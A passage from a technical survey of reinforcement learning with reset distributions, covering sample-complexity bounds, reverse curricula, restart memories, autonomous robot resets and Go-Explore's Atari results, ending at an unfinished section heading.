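Each is at least as large as the one before, and the last two, C_all and C_push, can differ widely. Suppose an episode begins in one of 1,000 states at random, and each state leads to its own distinct successor whatever the agent does. Every policy then visits the 1,000 states of each step equally often, so a uniform μ gives C_all = 1. But each move reaches one particular state with certainty, and μ gives that state a probability of only 1/1,000, so C_push = 1,000. Importantly, C_push also counts moves out of states that no policy can reach from the ordinary start.

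### Dropping completeness

Krishnamurthy and colleagues distinguish two difficulties in reinforcement learning. The first is exploration, which means finding the informative states, and a good μ solves it. The second is error amplification, in which mistakes in later steps distort what the learner infers about earlier ones. They ask whether a good μ is enough to control error amplification when Π isn't complete.

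PSDP can fail even in a two-step problem. In one example, two candidate policies for the last step have almost the same average return over the reset states, so PSDP picks the slightly worse one with constant probability. The wrong choice for the first step then averages 3/4 and the right one 1/4, so PSDP gets that step wrong too. The resulting policy falls short of the optimal one by more than 1, however close the two last-step averages are. This happens even though Π is realizable and C_conc is only 4, because μ includes a state that the agent never reaches from the ordinary start, which skews the averages.

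Their more general result applies to every algorithm, but in the agnostic setting. They construct tasks with C_conc = 6 on which finding a policy within 1/16 of the best takes a number of episodes exponential in H. The tasks are combination locks, in which only one hidden sequence of actions leads to the reward. Each situation appears as one of exponentially many observations, so the learner almost never sees the same one twice and can't recognise where it is. The reset distribution includes distractor states that behave like those on the correct path but have the opposite final reward. Any fixed sequence of actions from a reset therefore earns 1 exactly half the time, and the learner gets no information about the combination from the resets.

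This left the case in between, with a realizable Π. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, settled it in August 2026 with results obtained using the language model GPT 5.6 Pro. The answer depends on the measure of coverage:

| Assumption about Π | Bounded C_conc or C_all | Bounded C_push |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | polynomial in H | polynomial in H |
| Realizable | exponential in H | exponential in √H |
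| None (agnostic) | exponential in H | exponential in H |

### A lock that defeats backward learning

Li's construction for all-policy concentrability has no distractors with reversed rewards, and an optimal policy is available. Backward learning fails anyway.

In one example, a task lasts 40 steps and has a hidden sequence of correct actions. At each step the agent is in one of four hidden states: good, bad, verifier or neutral. Observations again almost never repeat, so only the rewards are informative. An ordinary episode begins in the good state.

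Up to step 20, an agent in the good or verifier state stays there if it acts correctly. A mistake moves it from good to bad, or from verifier to neutral. After step 20, an agent in the good state stays there whatever it does, but a mistake in the verifier state leads to bad. The agent can never leave the bad or neutral state. The final reward is 1 in the verifier state, 1/2 in good or neutral, and 0 in bad.

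From the ordinary start, the agent therefore needs 20 correct actions to earn 1/2, and its later actions don't matter. Guessing takes about a million episodes, as in the chain. In the chain, resets made the problem easy. Here, resets up to step 20 choose equally among the four hidden states, with these results:

| Hidden state at the reset | Mistake by step 20 | Correct up to step 20, mistake later | No mistakes |
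|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The learner can't tell which row it is in, so it sees only the mixture of rewards in each column. In both of the first two columns, half the episodes earn 1/2 and half earn 0. Getting the early actions right raises the reward from the good state by 1/2 and lowers the reward from the verifier state by 1/2, so the mixture stays the same. It changes only if the later actions are right as well.

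Normally, the learner could find those later actions first by learning backward. But resets after step 20 produce only good and bad states, where the agent's choices have no effect, so the learner can't discover the later part of the sequence from them. To test even the action at step 20, it must guess that action and the next 19 together, which again has a one in 1,048,576 chance of success. Li calls the later part a "poison" lock. It is useless for the actual task, but it keeps the learner from getting the information it needs.

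In this example, completeness would provide a policy that responds best when the later actions are wrong. At step 20, that policy takes the correct action in the good state and the wrong action in the verifier state. Li's class has no such policy because each of its policies takes the same action in every state at a given step.

After step 20, μ leaves out the verifier state. C_all still stays at 4 or below because no policy reaches that state from the ordinary start. But C_push is infinite, because the verifier state can lead to another verifier state to which μ gives zero probability.

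### Learning in blocks

If C_push is bounded, a better algorithm than PSDP exists. PSDP learns one step at a time, and without completeness its error can grow by a factor of C_push at every step. Li's BlockPSDP learns several steps at once. It resets to the beginning of a block, takes random actions until the block ends, and then follows the policy already learned for the later blocks. It keeps the block policy that did best on the episodes whose random actions happened to agree with it. Longer blocks make agreement rarer but give errors fewer boundaries at which to grow. With blocks of √H steps, the two costs roughly balance, and the number of episodes is at most a constant times

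(A·C_push)^(2√H) × H^(3/2)/ε² × log(H|Π|/δ),

where A is now the number of actions, ε the permitted shortfall and δ the permitted probability of failure.

For a task with 100 steps, two actions and C_push = 2, the first factor is 4²⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹². With a million policies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the whole expression comes to about 2 × 10¹⁸. The proof gives a tighter count of about 5 × 10¹⁴ episodes. The simplest alternative, which Li (2025) describes in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, is to act at random from the ordinary start and evaluate each policy on the episodes whose actions happen to match its own. This takes on the order of A^H × log|Π|/ε² episodes, or about 2 × 10³³ here. The proof's count is far lower, but 10¹⁴ episodes of 100 steps is still too many to run on a task of any complexity.

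Li also proves that some growth of this form is unavoidable, using a lock divided into √H blocks that all share one combination. Decoy states cancel the evidence in each block, much as the verifier state does, and the signal in each block is four times weaker than in the one before. At 100 steps, though, the shared combination is only ten actions long, so a learner that ignored the resets could try all 1,024 possibilities from the ordinary start, where the correct one earns a reward a quarter of the time. The upper and lower bounds agree on how the number of episodes needed grows with the horizon, but at this length they only place it somewhere between a few thousand and 10¹⁴.

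### Returning to states already seen

A learner that resets by sampling from μ cannot choose to return to a state it has already seen. Local simulator access lets it do so as often as it likes, but does not provide a good reset distribution.

Mhammedi and colleagues use resets to solve a problem in learning Q-values. A natural way to test an estimate is to compare it with the reward plus the highest estimate in the next state, and square the difference. With only one sample, this test can't distinguish noise from error. Suppose an action leads to a next state worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct estimate is 0.5, and its squared difference from either outcome is 0.25. A wrong estimate of 0 for an action that always leads to a state worth 0.5 also has a squared difference of 0.25. If the learner returns 100 times and averages the outcomes before squaring, the squared difference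 falls to about 0.0025 for the correct estimate but stays at 0.25 for the wrong one.

Earlier methods removed the noise indirectly, which required a value class with a completeness property of its own. The algorithm of Mhammedi and colleagues, SimGolf, needs only a class that contains the optimal Q-values. It picks the most optimistic Q-values that are still consistent with the data, runs the corresponding policy, and revisits each state–action pair on the way to test them. The number of samples grows as

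H⁵ × C_cov² × log|Q|/ε⁴,

up to logarithmic factors, where |Q| is the number of candidate value functions. C_cov, the coverability, is the concentrability of the best possible μ, taken here over state–action pairs. The learner never has to know that μ. Doubling the horizon multiplies this bound by 32, whereas it would square an exponential one.

SimGolf's guarantee applies to exogenous block MDPs, in which a small hidden state responds to the agent's actions but the observation also contains persistent noise that the agent can't influence. For example, a robot's camera may also show traffic outside the window. With 50 controllable states and four actions, the coverability is at most 200, however many images the camera can produce. Mhammedi and colleagues were the first to show that such problems are learnable in general, given a class of decoders that includes the right mapping from images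 to controllable states. Previous algorithms required the hidden dynamics to be deterministic or the observation to split into separate parts. Mhammedi and colleagues also conjecture that learning from ordinary starts alone, under the same assumptions as SimGolf, can take more than polynomially many samples.

SimGolf is impractical because no one knows how to search efficiently for the most optimistic value function. A second algorithm, Recursive Value Function Search (RVFS), avoids this search. It keeps a small set of informative state–action pairs. Whenever its value estimates fail a test at a new pair, it adds that pair to the set and refits the value estimates for later steps. But RVFS requires a stronger coverage condition and stronger assumptions about the value functions.

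The benefit doesn't carry over to learners that have only a policy class Π. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that such learners can need exponentially many samples, even with a generative model and a complete Π, on tasks where some μ has C_conc = 2. In their construction, the useful states at each step have 2^H possible observations and the useless ones have 2^(2H). At H = 20, an observation picked at random is useful about once in a million tries. A good μ would solve the problem, but the learner can't find one by sampling. This is compatible with SimGolf's guarantee because the matching class of value functions Q is so large that log|Q| is exponential in H.

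Combining μ-resets with a local simulator removes the obstacle in at least one setting. For block MDPs, where a small number of hidden states produce all the observations, Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an algorithm that uses both and needs only polynomially many samples. It makes no assumption about Π, but C_push must be bounded. In their earlier lock, for example, the learner can return to one observation at the last step, try both actions, and work out from the rewards which kind of state it is in, despite the distractors.

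### From worst cases to practice

Coverage ensures that rewards and mistakes turn up in the data, but the learner must still attribute them to the right decisions, and in all the locks above it fails to do so. The constructions cause this failure by making each observation unrecognisable. Real observations are rarely like that, as two screenshots of the same room in a game look alike and a network will usually treat them alike. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that in block MDPs, a learner with a suitable class of decoders can learn efficiently from ordinary starts, without resets. The lower bounds are therefore best read as limits on algorithms that know nothing about how observations relate to states, rather than as evidence that a typical simulator task with a broad μ will take exponentially long.

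The cancelling rewards are less artificial, because a reset distribution that includes many states the agent would never reach can make a bad action look good on average. A network with limited capacity may be unable to act differently in those states and in the ones the agent does reach. This is the theoretical counterpart of Tavakoli and colleagues' warning about altered starts and small networks.

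The positive results are also still some distance from practical use. CPI's guarantee assumes a greedy policy chooser, and Kakade and Langford don't say how many samples the chooser would need. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), CPI still has no version with function approximation that preserves its guaranteed improvement at each step. PSDP needs completeness, which is hard to verify for a neural network.

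Most of these results also take μ as given. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing it using prior knowledge of the states that an optimal policy tends to visit. A correct solution to a maths problem provides such knowledge. Setlur and colleagues take their starting states from correct solutions, and they have a separate guarantee for these solution prefixes. Without such knowledge, the learner has to build its reset distribution from states it can find itself.

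## Starts near the goal, from memory, and from a second policy

The theory above fixes the reset distribution before training begins. In practice, the most useful starts change as the agent improves, since a start that is too hard at first may be about right later. Researchers have therefore tried adjusting the starts during training, and one of the first methods was to work backward from a known success.

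### Working backward from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues trained a simulated seven-joint robot arm to slide a ring onto a tight-fitting peg in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The arm earns a reward only when the ring is near the bottom of the peg. A reward for moving the ring closer tends to teach the arm to hold it beside the peg, because getting the ring onto the peg requires first lifting it over the top.

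The ordinary starts in this task already cover all feasible arm positions with the ring within 40 cm of the bottom of the peg. A similarly broad spread was enough in the chain of twenty states, but here Trust Region Policy Optimisation (TRPO), a standard policy-gradient method, learned to succeed from only about 10% of the starts, essentially those where the ring was already on the peg. In a second task, inserting and turning a key, it succeeded from about 2%. Florensa and colleagues explain a similar failure in a maze by noting that the few early successes often come from one side of the goal, and the network then learns to move in the same direction from everywhere.

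Their own method, reverse curriculum generation, expands outward from the goal:

1. Begin with a list that contains a single goal state, such as the ring on the peg.
2. Pick states from the list, take 50 random actions from each, and save every state on the way until there are 10,000. Keep a random 200 of them.
3. Add 100 good starts from earlier rounds, so that the agent doesn't forget them.
4. Train from these 300 starts, using five TRPO updates of 50,000 steps each.
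5. Keep the starts from which the agent succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and return to step 2.

Below a 10% success rate the agent gets almost no reward, and above 90% it has little left to learn. To save steps, the method estimates these success rates from the training episodes themselves. An episode can last 500 steps, so a round may contain as few as 500 episodes for its 300 starts. A start with two attempts falls between the two limits only if one attempt succeeded and the other failed. The random walks add about 4% to the steps in each round, and every state they produce is physically possible, whereas adding noise directly to the joint angles could put the arm inside the peg.

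With this curriculum, the arm learned to succeed from many distant positions in both tasks. A version without the selection in step 5 also beat training from the ordinary starts but learned more slowly, so expanding outward and selecting by difficulty both helped. However, the test positions came from long random walks away from the goal, so positions that such walks rarely reach would be missing from both training and testing.

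Relying on random walks limits the method to tasks where random actions can lead from the goal to every ordinary start and back, which rules out tasks with major irreversible steps. Even when a path exists, a random walk may almost never find it. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) avoids random walks by sampling starts backward along demonstrations, and it also varies other aspects of the task's difficulty. In *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* (2021), Chiu, Lee and colleagues point out that the starts in any one round can be biased, which makes the policy overfit or slows the expansion. They train several agents in parallel and periodically exchange their critics, the networks that estimate values. This improved performance and convergence.

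### One demonstration, played from the end

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, worked backward along one recorded game. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps. Their method, now usually called the backward algorithm, has four steps:

1. Record a demonstration with the full game state at each moment, and set the reset point near the end.
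2. Start 1,024 parallel copies of the game from states at or just before the reset point, and train on the resulting episodes with PPO.
3. Count an episode as a success if it scores at least as much as the demonstrator did from the same point onwards.
4. If at least 20% of episodes succeed, move the reset point a little earlier. Stop once the agent succeeds from the beginning of the game.

The agent only has to match the demonstrator's score; it doesn't imitate the demonstrator's actions. Because its network uses several recent frames, each episode begins by replaying a short piece of the demonstration. The training update excludes these replayed steps.

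Salimans and Chen first tested the method on the "blind cliff walk", which works like the chain of twenty states. When every episode starts at the first state, the number of steps needed again grows exponentially with the number of states, N. When the start moves back one state at a time, each of the N states takes on the order of N steps, so the total grows as N². For 20 states, that is about 400 steps, ignoring constant factors. Their measurements showed the same two growth rates.

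In Montezuma's Revenge, the demonstration scored 71,500 points and the trained agent scored 74,500. The best earlier method in Salimans and Chen's comparison scored 41,098. The agent collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which the demonstrators hadn't known about. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames, or roughly 26 years of play at 60 frames a second. Because of this, Salimans and Chen could not measure how much the result varies between runs.

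Hosu and Rebedea had already restored demonstration states in Atari games in 2016, but they did not move the start steadily backward. Salimans and Chen found that doing so was vital to getting any benefit from the demonstration. They also tried schedules fixed in advance, and concluded that on a game this hard, when the reset point moves has to depend on the agent's progress.

The agent learned behaviour that was fairly specific to one route. Its average score dropped to about 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 on every frame, and to 8,400 when the agent took random actions 1% of the time. Salimans and Chen note that such disturbances also lower human scores, but by less. For two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall, they found no settings that worked for the whole curriculum. Part of the difficulty is that the agent rarely reaches the exact states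 from which it practised earlier, so it has to recognise similar ones. Even so, Go-Explore later used the backward algorithm to make its discovered trajectories robust to noise.

### Restarting from memory

An agent with neither a goal state nor a demonstration can still return to its own past. Tavakoli and colleagues store visited states in a "restart memory" and compare three ways of choosing among them:

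- Uniform restarts give the 20,000 most recent states equal probability.
- Prioritised restarts favour states where the value estimate was badly wrong. The error is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), and the probability is proportional to |δ|^0.4, after adding a small constant to |δ|. A state with ten times the error is then about 2.5 times as likely to be chosen.
- Episodic restarts keep the highest-scoring episodes and draw states from those.

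Prioritising old transitions in a replay buffer distorts how often each outcome seems to occur, so it needs a statistical correction. Restarts don't need this correction because the environment generates a new transition at every step.

Episodic restarts have a different problem when the goal changes between episodes. Episodes with an easy goal score highly, as do restarts from them, and together they soon fill almost all of the memory. Tavakoli and colleagues therefore group each restarted episode with the ordinary episode it came from and limit the size of each group.

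They added these restarts to PPO and tested the trained agents from the ordinary starts. Uniform and prioritised restarts gave mild improvements on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and large ones on Humanoid, a harder walking task. Prioritised restarts did slightly better than uniform ones on HalfCheetah but worse on Humanoid, so the results don't clearly favour prioritising. Episodic restarts helped a little in a reaching task with a changing goal.

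The most striking result came from Thrower, where a robot arm earns a reward only for throwing a ball into a goal region. All 42 runs with episodic restarts learned the task, reaching a success rate of just under 50%. Plain PPO did equally well in 20% of its runs and learned nothing useful in the rest. But Tavakoli and colleagues included only runs in which the ball hit the goal by chance within the first 50,000 steps, which happens about 10% of the time. The memory therefore helped the agent learn from a rare success that it first had to achieve by chance.

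### How new starts can change the best policy

A small example shows why Tavakoli and colleagues warn about combining altered starts with a limited network. Suppose a policy can't distinguish two states, A and B, so must take the same action in both. Each episode lasts one step. Going left earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and going right earns 0 in A and 3 in B.

| Starts | Share in A | Average for left | Average for right |
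|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Uniform | 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 90% ordinary, 10% uniform | 86% | 0.86 | 0.42 |

Training from uniform starts favours going right, which earns only a third as much as going left from the ordinary starts. Training from the mixture favours going left, the better choice here, but in other cases it can favour the worse one. If going right in B earned 8, the mixture would favour going right, by 1.12 to 0.86, even though going left would still be better from the ordinary starts, by 0.90 to 0.80.

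Tavakoli and colleagues suggest that this bias can be worth accepting when the agent would otherwise struggle to learn any reasonable policy.

### Improvement in every state

A test from the ordinary start can't show whether the policy has improved elsewhere. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Position*, as part of arguing that reinforcement-learning research relies too much on benchmark scores. They used a Four Rooms maze with one goal ten steps away, worth 5, and another seventeen steps away, worth 10. On a third of moves, the agent went in a direction it didn't choose.

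Their restart method picks a visited state with probability inversely proportional to its visit count, so a state with 10 visits is 100 times as likely to be the start as one with 1,000. They compared this with a bonus for rarely tried actions, a combination of the two, and uniform starts over the whole maze. For each state, they took the difference between the learned policy's expected return and the best possible return for a policy that sometimes acts at random. They then combined these differences into a single distance.

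Across 100 runs per method, restarts improved the policy in larger parts of the maze. They did about as well as uniform starts, even though the agent had to discover the states for itself. In a related test, adding restarts to the exploration bonus made the agent spend more time in the farthest room, no matter how large the bonus was or how random the moves were.

However, no method, not even uniform starts, came close to the best values everywhere. Jordan and colleagues suspect this is partly because the learning rate never decreases, but they did not test this. As in the loops of Oliviers and Vinnicombe, visiting every state was not enough by itself.

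### Robots that move to their own starts

A physical robot can't jump to a saved state, so it has to get there by acting. The standard solution is to train a second policy to undo the task, so a robot that practises closing a door also learns to open it. Early versions returned to the ordinary start each time, but since the robot has to travel anyway, it can go to a more useful starting state instead.

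Value-accelerated Persistent Reinforcement Learning (VaPRL), the method in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, applies the idea of a reverse curriculum. It considers the recorded states whose estimated value for reaching the goal is above a threshold and picks the one closest to the ordinary start. In its two sparse-reward tasks, success is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the threshold is 0.1, so a start 100 steps from the goal qualifies when the policy succeeds from it about 27% of the time. As the policy improves, the chosen start moves back towards the ordinary one. VaPRL doesn't need a separate policy for the return trip, because its policy takes the desired state as an input and can aim for either the next start or the goal.

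*A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* presents Matching Expert Distributions for Autonomous Learning (MEDAL), which trains a second policy. A classifier learns to distinguish states in demonstrations from states this policy visits, and the policy earns more reward the more its states resemble those in the demonstrations. The robot therefore starts practising from both easy and hard points along successful routes. Unlike VaPRL, MEDAL doesn't need a reward function that can score arbitrary goals, which may be hard to provide on a real robot.

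Both papers tested their choice of starts separately from how to reach them, using a simulated tabletop where a gripper moves a mug to one of four places. VaPRL's starts led to better performance than either the ordinary start or uniformly random ones. In the MEDAL paper, training from states an optimal policy visits was faster than training from the ordinary start, and it improved performance from the ordinary start by nearly 18%. This comparison is close to a direct test of Kakade and Langford's bound, which is tightest when the reset distribution matches the states an optimal policy visits.

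The MEDAL paper also compared complete methods on three simulated tasks. The table gives the average final return over five runs, where 1 is the maximum and all tests begin from the ordinary start:

| Where practice attempts begin | Tabletop | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wherever the last attempt ended | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary start, reached by the robot | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
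| Novel states, reached by the robot | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL's chosen starts | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Demonstration states (MEDAL) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary start, restored by the simulator | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the tabletop task, every method that has the robot move to its own starting position did better than ordinary resets, including the one that aims for the ordinary start. This may be because the robot never returns to exactly the same position, so its starts vary slightly. The difference is uncertain, though, because the standard error for ordinary resets is 0.11. The ways of choosing starts differ most clearly on the peg task, but that task also shows how much performance drops without resets. Without them, the robot can push the peg somewhere awkward, whereas an ordinary reset puts the peg back every few hundred steps.

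VaPRL mainly reduces human effort. On the tabletop, it needed an outside reset only once every 200,000 steps instead of every 200, and in each of its three tasks it needed fewer than 20 resets in total. However, it needs more interaction, because only about half of its steps go towards practising the task itself. The method also assumes that the robot can always recover from its mistakes. An object that rolled out of reach would halt training until someone fetched it.

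### Unrecoverable starts

Random starts can put an agent in states from which no policy could recover. Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton that carries people who can't walk, to keep its balance in simulation after pushes of up to 800 newtons. If an episode begins with the exoskeleton tilted too far and moving too fast, it falls whatever it does. It learns little from such episodes, and they can make training unstable.

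Ideally, the starts would cover every state from which recovery is possible, but that set depends on what the best policy can do, which nobody knows before training. Duburcq and colleagues instead drew starts from planned motions, such as standing, turning, and walking forwards or backwards, and added random noise. These states are feasible and close to stable, while the noise and the pushes make the task difficult. The trained policy worked on the real exoskeleton with different users, although this also depended on carefully designed rules for ending episodes and on training for smooth movements.

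Reverse curriculum generation discards starts from which the agent can't reach the goal, because their success rate is zero. It also discards starts that are only too hard for now, but random walks from nearby states can find those again later. A plain restart memory doesn't filter starts by success rate, so if the agent falls, the memory may also contain the moments just before the fall.

### When restarts fail

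More recent results on restarts are mixed. *Adaptive Restart Distributions for Accelerating Reinforcement Learning* (Saia, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, describes a second agent that chooses where the first agent's episodes start. In the experiments, this second agent is a memory of up to 1,024 states with fixed rules for storing and sampling them. Half of all episodes start from a state in the memory. The first agent learns with Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy algorithm.

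Starts chosen by hand helped in a simple task where a point moves around a wall. Without them, the agent made no measurable progress in 600,000 steps. One extra start let it learn, while three made it learn faster but less stably. In a maze with a four-legged robot, two hand-placed starts made the results worse. The agent explored around each start without learning to travel between the two. Saia notes that these starts were unrealistic, because the robot appeared in its default pose with zero velocity, unlike a robot that had walked there.

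Starting from a memory of states the robot had already visited worked better in the same maze, where the robot also received a bonus for novelty. The best version of this memory kept a varied set of states, favoured those with higher rewards, and was the only one to reach high success consistently. Starting at random points along a successful trajectory was less reliable. One version did better than the best memory, but most did worse, often with sudden drops in performance partway through training. Saia attributes the drops to the abrupt change in starts and suggests moving the start gradually along the trajectory, as the backward algorithm does.

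Restarts hurt performance in a task where a robot arm moves a cube to a different target in each episode. Saia attributes this to the memory favouring states close to earlier targets, which are of little use for the next one. Tavakoli and colleagues had seen a mild benefit with changing goals, but they grouped stored episodes by their origin and used restarts for only 10% of the steps. On HalfCheetah, where the agent can easily reach good states from the ordinary start, Saia found small early gains that had mostly disappeared by the end.

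These comparisons used five runs each, and the results varied widely. In the maze, three versions restarted from very similar sets of places but ended with success rates of about 20%, 41% and 63%, and Saia could not identify why. Jordan and colleagues found that ranking algorithms across standard benchmarks can require 100 or more runs per algorithm and task before the usual confidence intervals are reliable. By that measure, Saia's results are better evidence of how restarts can fail than of which memory rule is best.

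## Go-Explore: returning to archived states in Atari games and robotics

The restart memories in the last section serve an agent that learns as it explores, but Go-Explore separates exploration from learning. In its best-known version, a search repeatedly restarts from saved states and takes random actions, and policy training begins only after the search has found a high-scoring route. A team at Uber AI Labs announced the method in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018), and *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gave the full account in *Nature*.

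### Detachment and derailment

A common way to make an agent explore is to give it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus for a state shrinks with every visit. Lehman and colleagues describe an agent that starts between the entrances to a west maze and an east maze. It happens to go west and, following the bonus, explores half of that maze. Then some random moves take it into the east maze, where everything is new, and it explores that maze completely. Half of the west maze is still unexplored, but nothing draws the agent back, because it has already used up the bonus along the route there and its network may have forgotten the route while learning the east maze. This failure, in which an agent loses track of a promising place to explore from, is called detachment.

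Derailment affects an agent that still knows the route. Suppose the edge of the explored part of the west maze is 100 moves away, and each move has a 5% chance of being a random one that spoils the attempt. The agent then arrives 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% of the time. Cutting the chance to 1% raises this to 37%, but the agent then makes only about one random move in a hundred after it arrives, so it barely explores. Reducing the randomness gradually over training doesn't help much either because, as Ecoffet and colleagues point out, the agent has almost stopped exploring by the time it can reach such a distant place.

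Ecoffet and colleagues don't rely on a policy to act confidently in familiar states and randomly in new ones. A policy could do this in principle, but neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike any they have trained on.

### The loop

Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has been, grouped into cells of similar states. For each cell, the archive holds one saved state and the actions that led to it. The archive starts with only the initial state, and the algorithm repeats five steps:

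1. Choose a cell, with probability proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of earlier searches that passed through it.
2. Return to the cell by restoring its saved state.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions. Each action repeats the previous one with probability 95%, which keeps the agent moving in one direction for a while.
4. Work out which cell each new state belongs to.
5. Add any new cells to the archive. If a cell is already there, replace its entry only if the new route has a higher score or is shorter.

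Under this rule, a cell with 10 visits is about ten times as likely to be the start as one with 1,000. This preference for less-visited cells is milder than in the maze experiment of Jordan and colleagues. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) compares the loop to classical planners, which pick a point on the frontier, travel there without exploring, and then search from there.

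The chain of twenty states shows why random actions can be enough. From the first state, a random agent needs about a million episodes to reach the reward. With an archive, each attempt can instead restore a saved state, chosen uniformly, and take one random action. When the archive holds k states, the agent picks the deepest one with probability 1/k and then acts correctly half the time, so reaching a new state takes 2k attempts on average. Adding this up from k = 1 to 20 gives 420 attempts. The agent needs fewer attempts because the archive saves each new state, so it doesn't have to repeat the actions that led there.

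### Turning game frames into cells

An Atari frame has 160 × 210 pixels, and almost no two frames are identical. Go-Explore converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it and reduces the number of grey levels. In one example from 2018, the result is an 11 × 8 grid with 8 grey levels. Frames that look the same after these steps share a cell.

If the cells are too fine, every flicker of an enemy creates a new one, so the archive grows too large and the search spends its time on near-duplicates. If they are too coarse, the agent can cross a whole room without reaching a new cell, so the archive doesn't record the progress. With only a single cell, exploration stops.

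The 2021 version looks for a compromise automatically. It tries different settings on a sample of up to 10,000 recent frames and gives each setting the score

H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1),

where n is the number of cells the setting produces and T is a target number. H measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells, and equals 1 if every cell has the same share. With a target of 100, a setting that spreads the frames evenly over 100 cells scores 1. An even spread over 400 cells scores 0.5. A setting with 100 cells, one of which holds half the frames, scores about 0.65. The algorithm repeats this search at intervals, so the cells change as the agent reaches parts of the game that look different.

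Shrunken frames can't distinguish places that look the same, and many of Pitfall's 255 rooms look identical. In 2018, Lehman and colleagues reached 22 rooms and earned no reward when they used shrunken frames as cells. When they defined a cell by the room number and the agent's position, the search found all 255 rooms. For Montezuma's Revenge, they added the level and the keys the agent was holding. Small hand-written programs extract this information from the screen, but only the search uses it, and the final policy still plays from pixels.

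Other researchers have tried to avoid both hand-written features and shrunken frames. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) describes one such variant, Latent Go-Explore, which learns a compressed representation of states and restarts from sparsely visited parts of it. Lu and colleagues note that it needs periodic retraining and could easily miss rare discoveries.

### From action sequences to a policy

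The exploration phase produces lists of actions. Replaying a list in an identical game gives the same score every time, but if an enemy appears a moment later, a jump from the list may land on that enemy. A second phase, robustification, therefore trains a neural network that can cope with such changes.

Robustification uses the backward algorithm of Salimans and Chen, with routes from the search in place of a human demonstration. Lehman and colleagues had found that algorithm somewhat unreliable with a single route. The 2021 version uses ten routes, each from a separate exploration run, and picks one at random for each episode. Some episodes also begin at the ordinary start of the game. Training includes "sticky actions", which randomly repeat the previous action and had lowered the score of Salimans and Chen's agent. Tests also use sticky actions and begin with a random pause of up to 30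 steps.

Each exploration run took 2 billion frames, so ten runs took 20 billion. Robustification took another 10 billion, except for Solaris, which took 20 billion. The usual total of 30 billion frames is about 16 years of play at 60 frames a second. With hand-defined cells, an exploration run took 1 billion frames and robustification took 10 billion, except for Pitfall, which took 15 billion.

### Eleven Atari games

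Ecoffet and colleagues focused on eleven games that were known to be hard to explore or on which earlier methods still scored below humans. The table gives average scores for Go-Explore with downscaled frames as cells. "Earlier best" covers only methods tested with sticky actions, so it excludes Agent57, a method from about the same time that was tested without them.

| Game | Exploration phase | Final policy | Earlier best | Average human | Agent57 |
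|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 131,216 | 197,376 | 1,383 | 2,630 | 61,508 |
| Bowling | 247 | 260 | 69 | 160 | 251 |
| Centipede | 613,815 | 1,422,628 | 10,166 | 12,017 | 412,848 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 34 | 30 | 33 |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 | 3,906 | 3,351 | 19,214 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall | 6,945 | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 | 18,756 |
| Private Eye | 60,529 | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 | 79,717 |
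| Skiing | −4,242 | −3,660 | −10,386 | −4,336 | −4,203 |
| Solaris | 20,306 | 19,671 | 3,282 | 12,326 | 44,200 |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 | 1,916 | 1,187 | 2,628 |

The final policies beat the average human in all eleven games, although only narrowly in Pitfall.

In seven games, the trained policy scored higher than the routes it learned from. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that training makes fine adjustments better than random search does and can follow the best of ten routes. But in Gravitar the policy lost over 40% of the exploration score, and it also lost some in Solaris and Venture. Some of what the search finds evidently stops working once the game becomes unpredictable. The paper also claims that the exploration phase reached superhuman scores in all 55 Atari games tested, but the team did not train robust policies for 44 of them, so for those games the claim covers only routes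 in a deterministic game.

With hand-defined cells, the scores rose to 1,731,645 in Montezuma's Revenge and 102,571 in Pitfall, where the maximum is 112,000. The Montezuma's Revenge score is about 40 times the score with shrunken frames and exceeds the human world record of 1.2 million. Go-Explore still explores at random, so the gain comes from what counts as a new place and from a better choice of where to restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, it also favours cells with unexplored neighbours and cells where the agent holds more keys, and it divides a cell's weight by ten for every level the cell is behind the furthest level reached. The neighbour information helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in Pitfall.

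### A robot and four shelves

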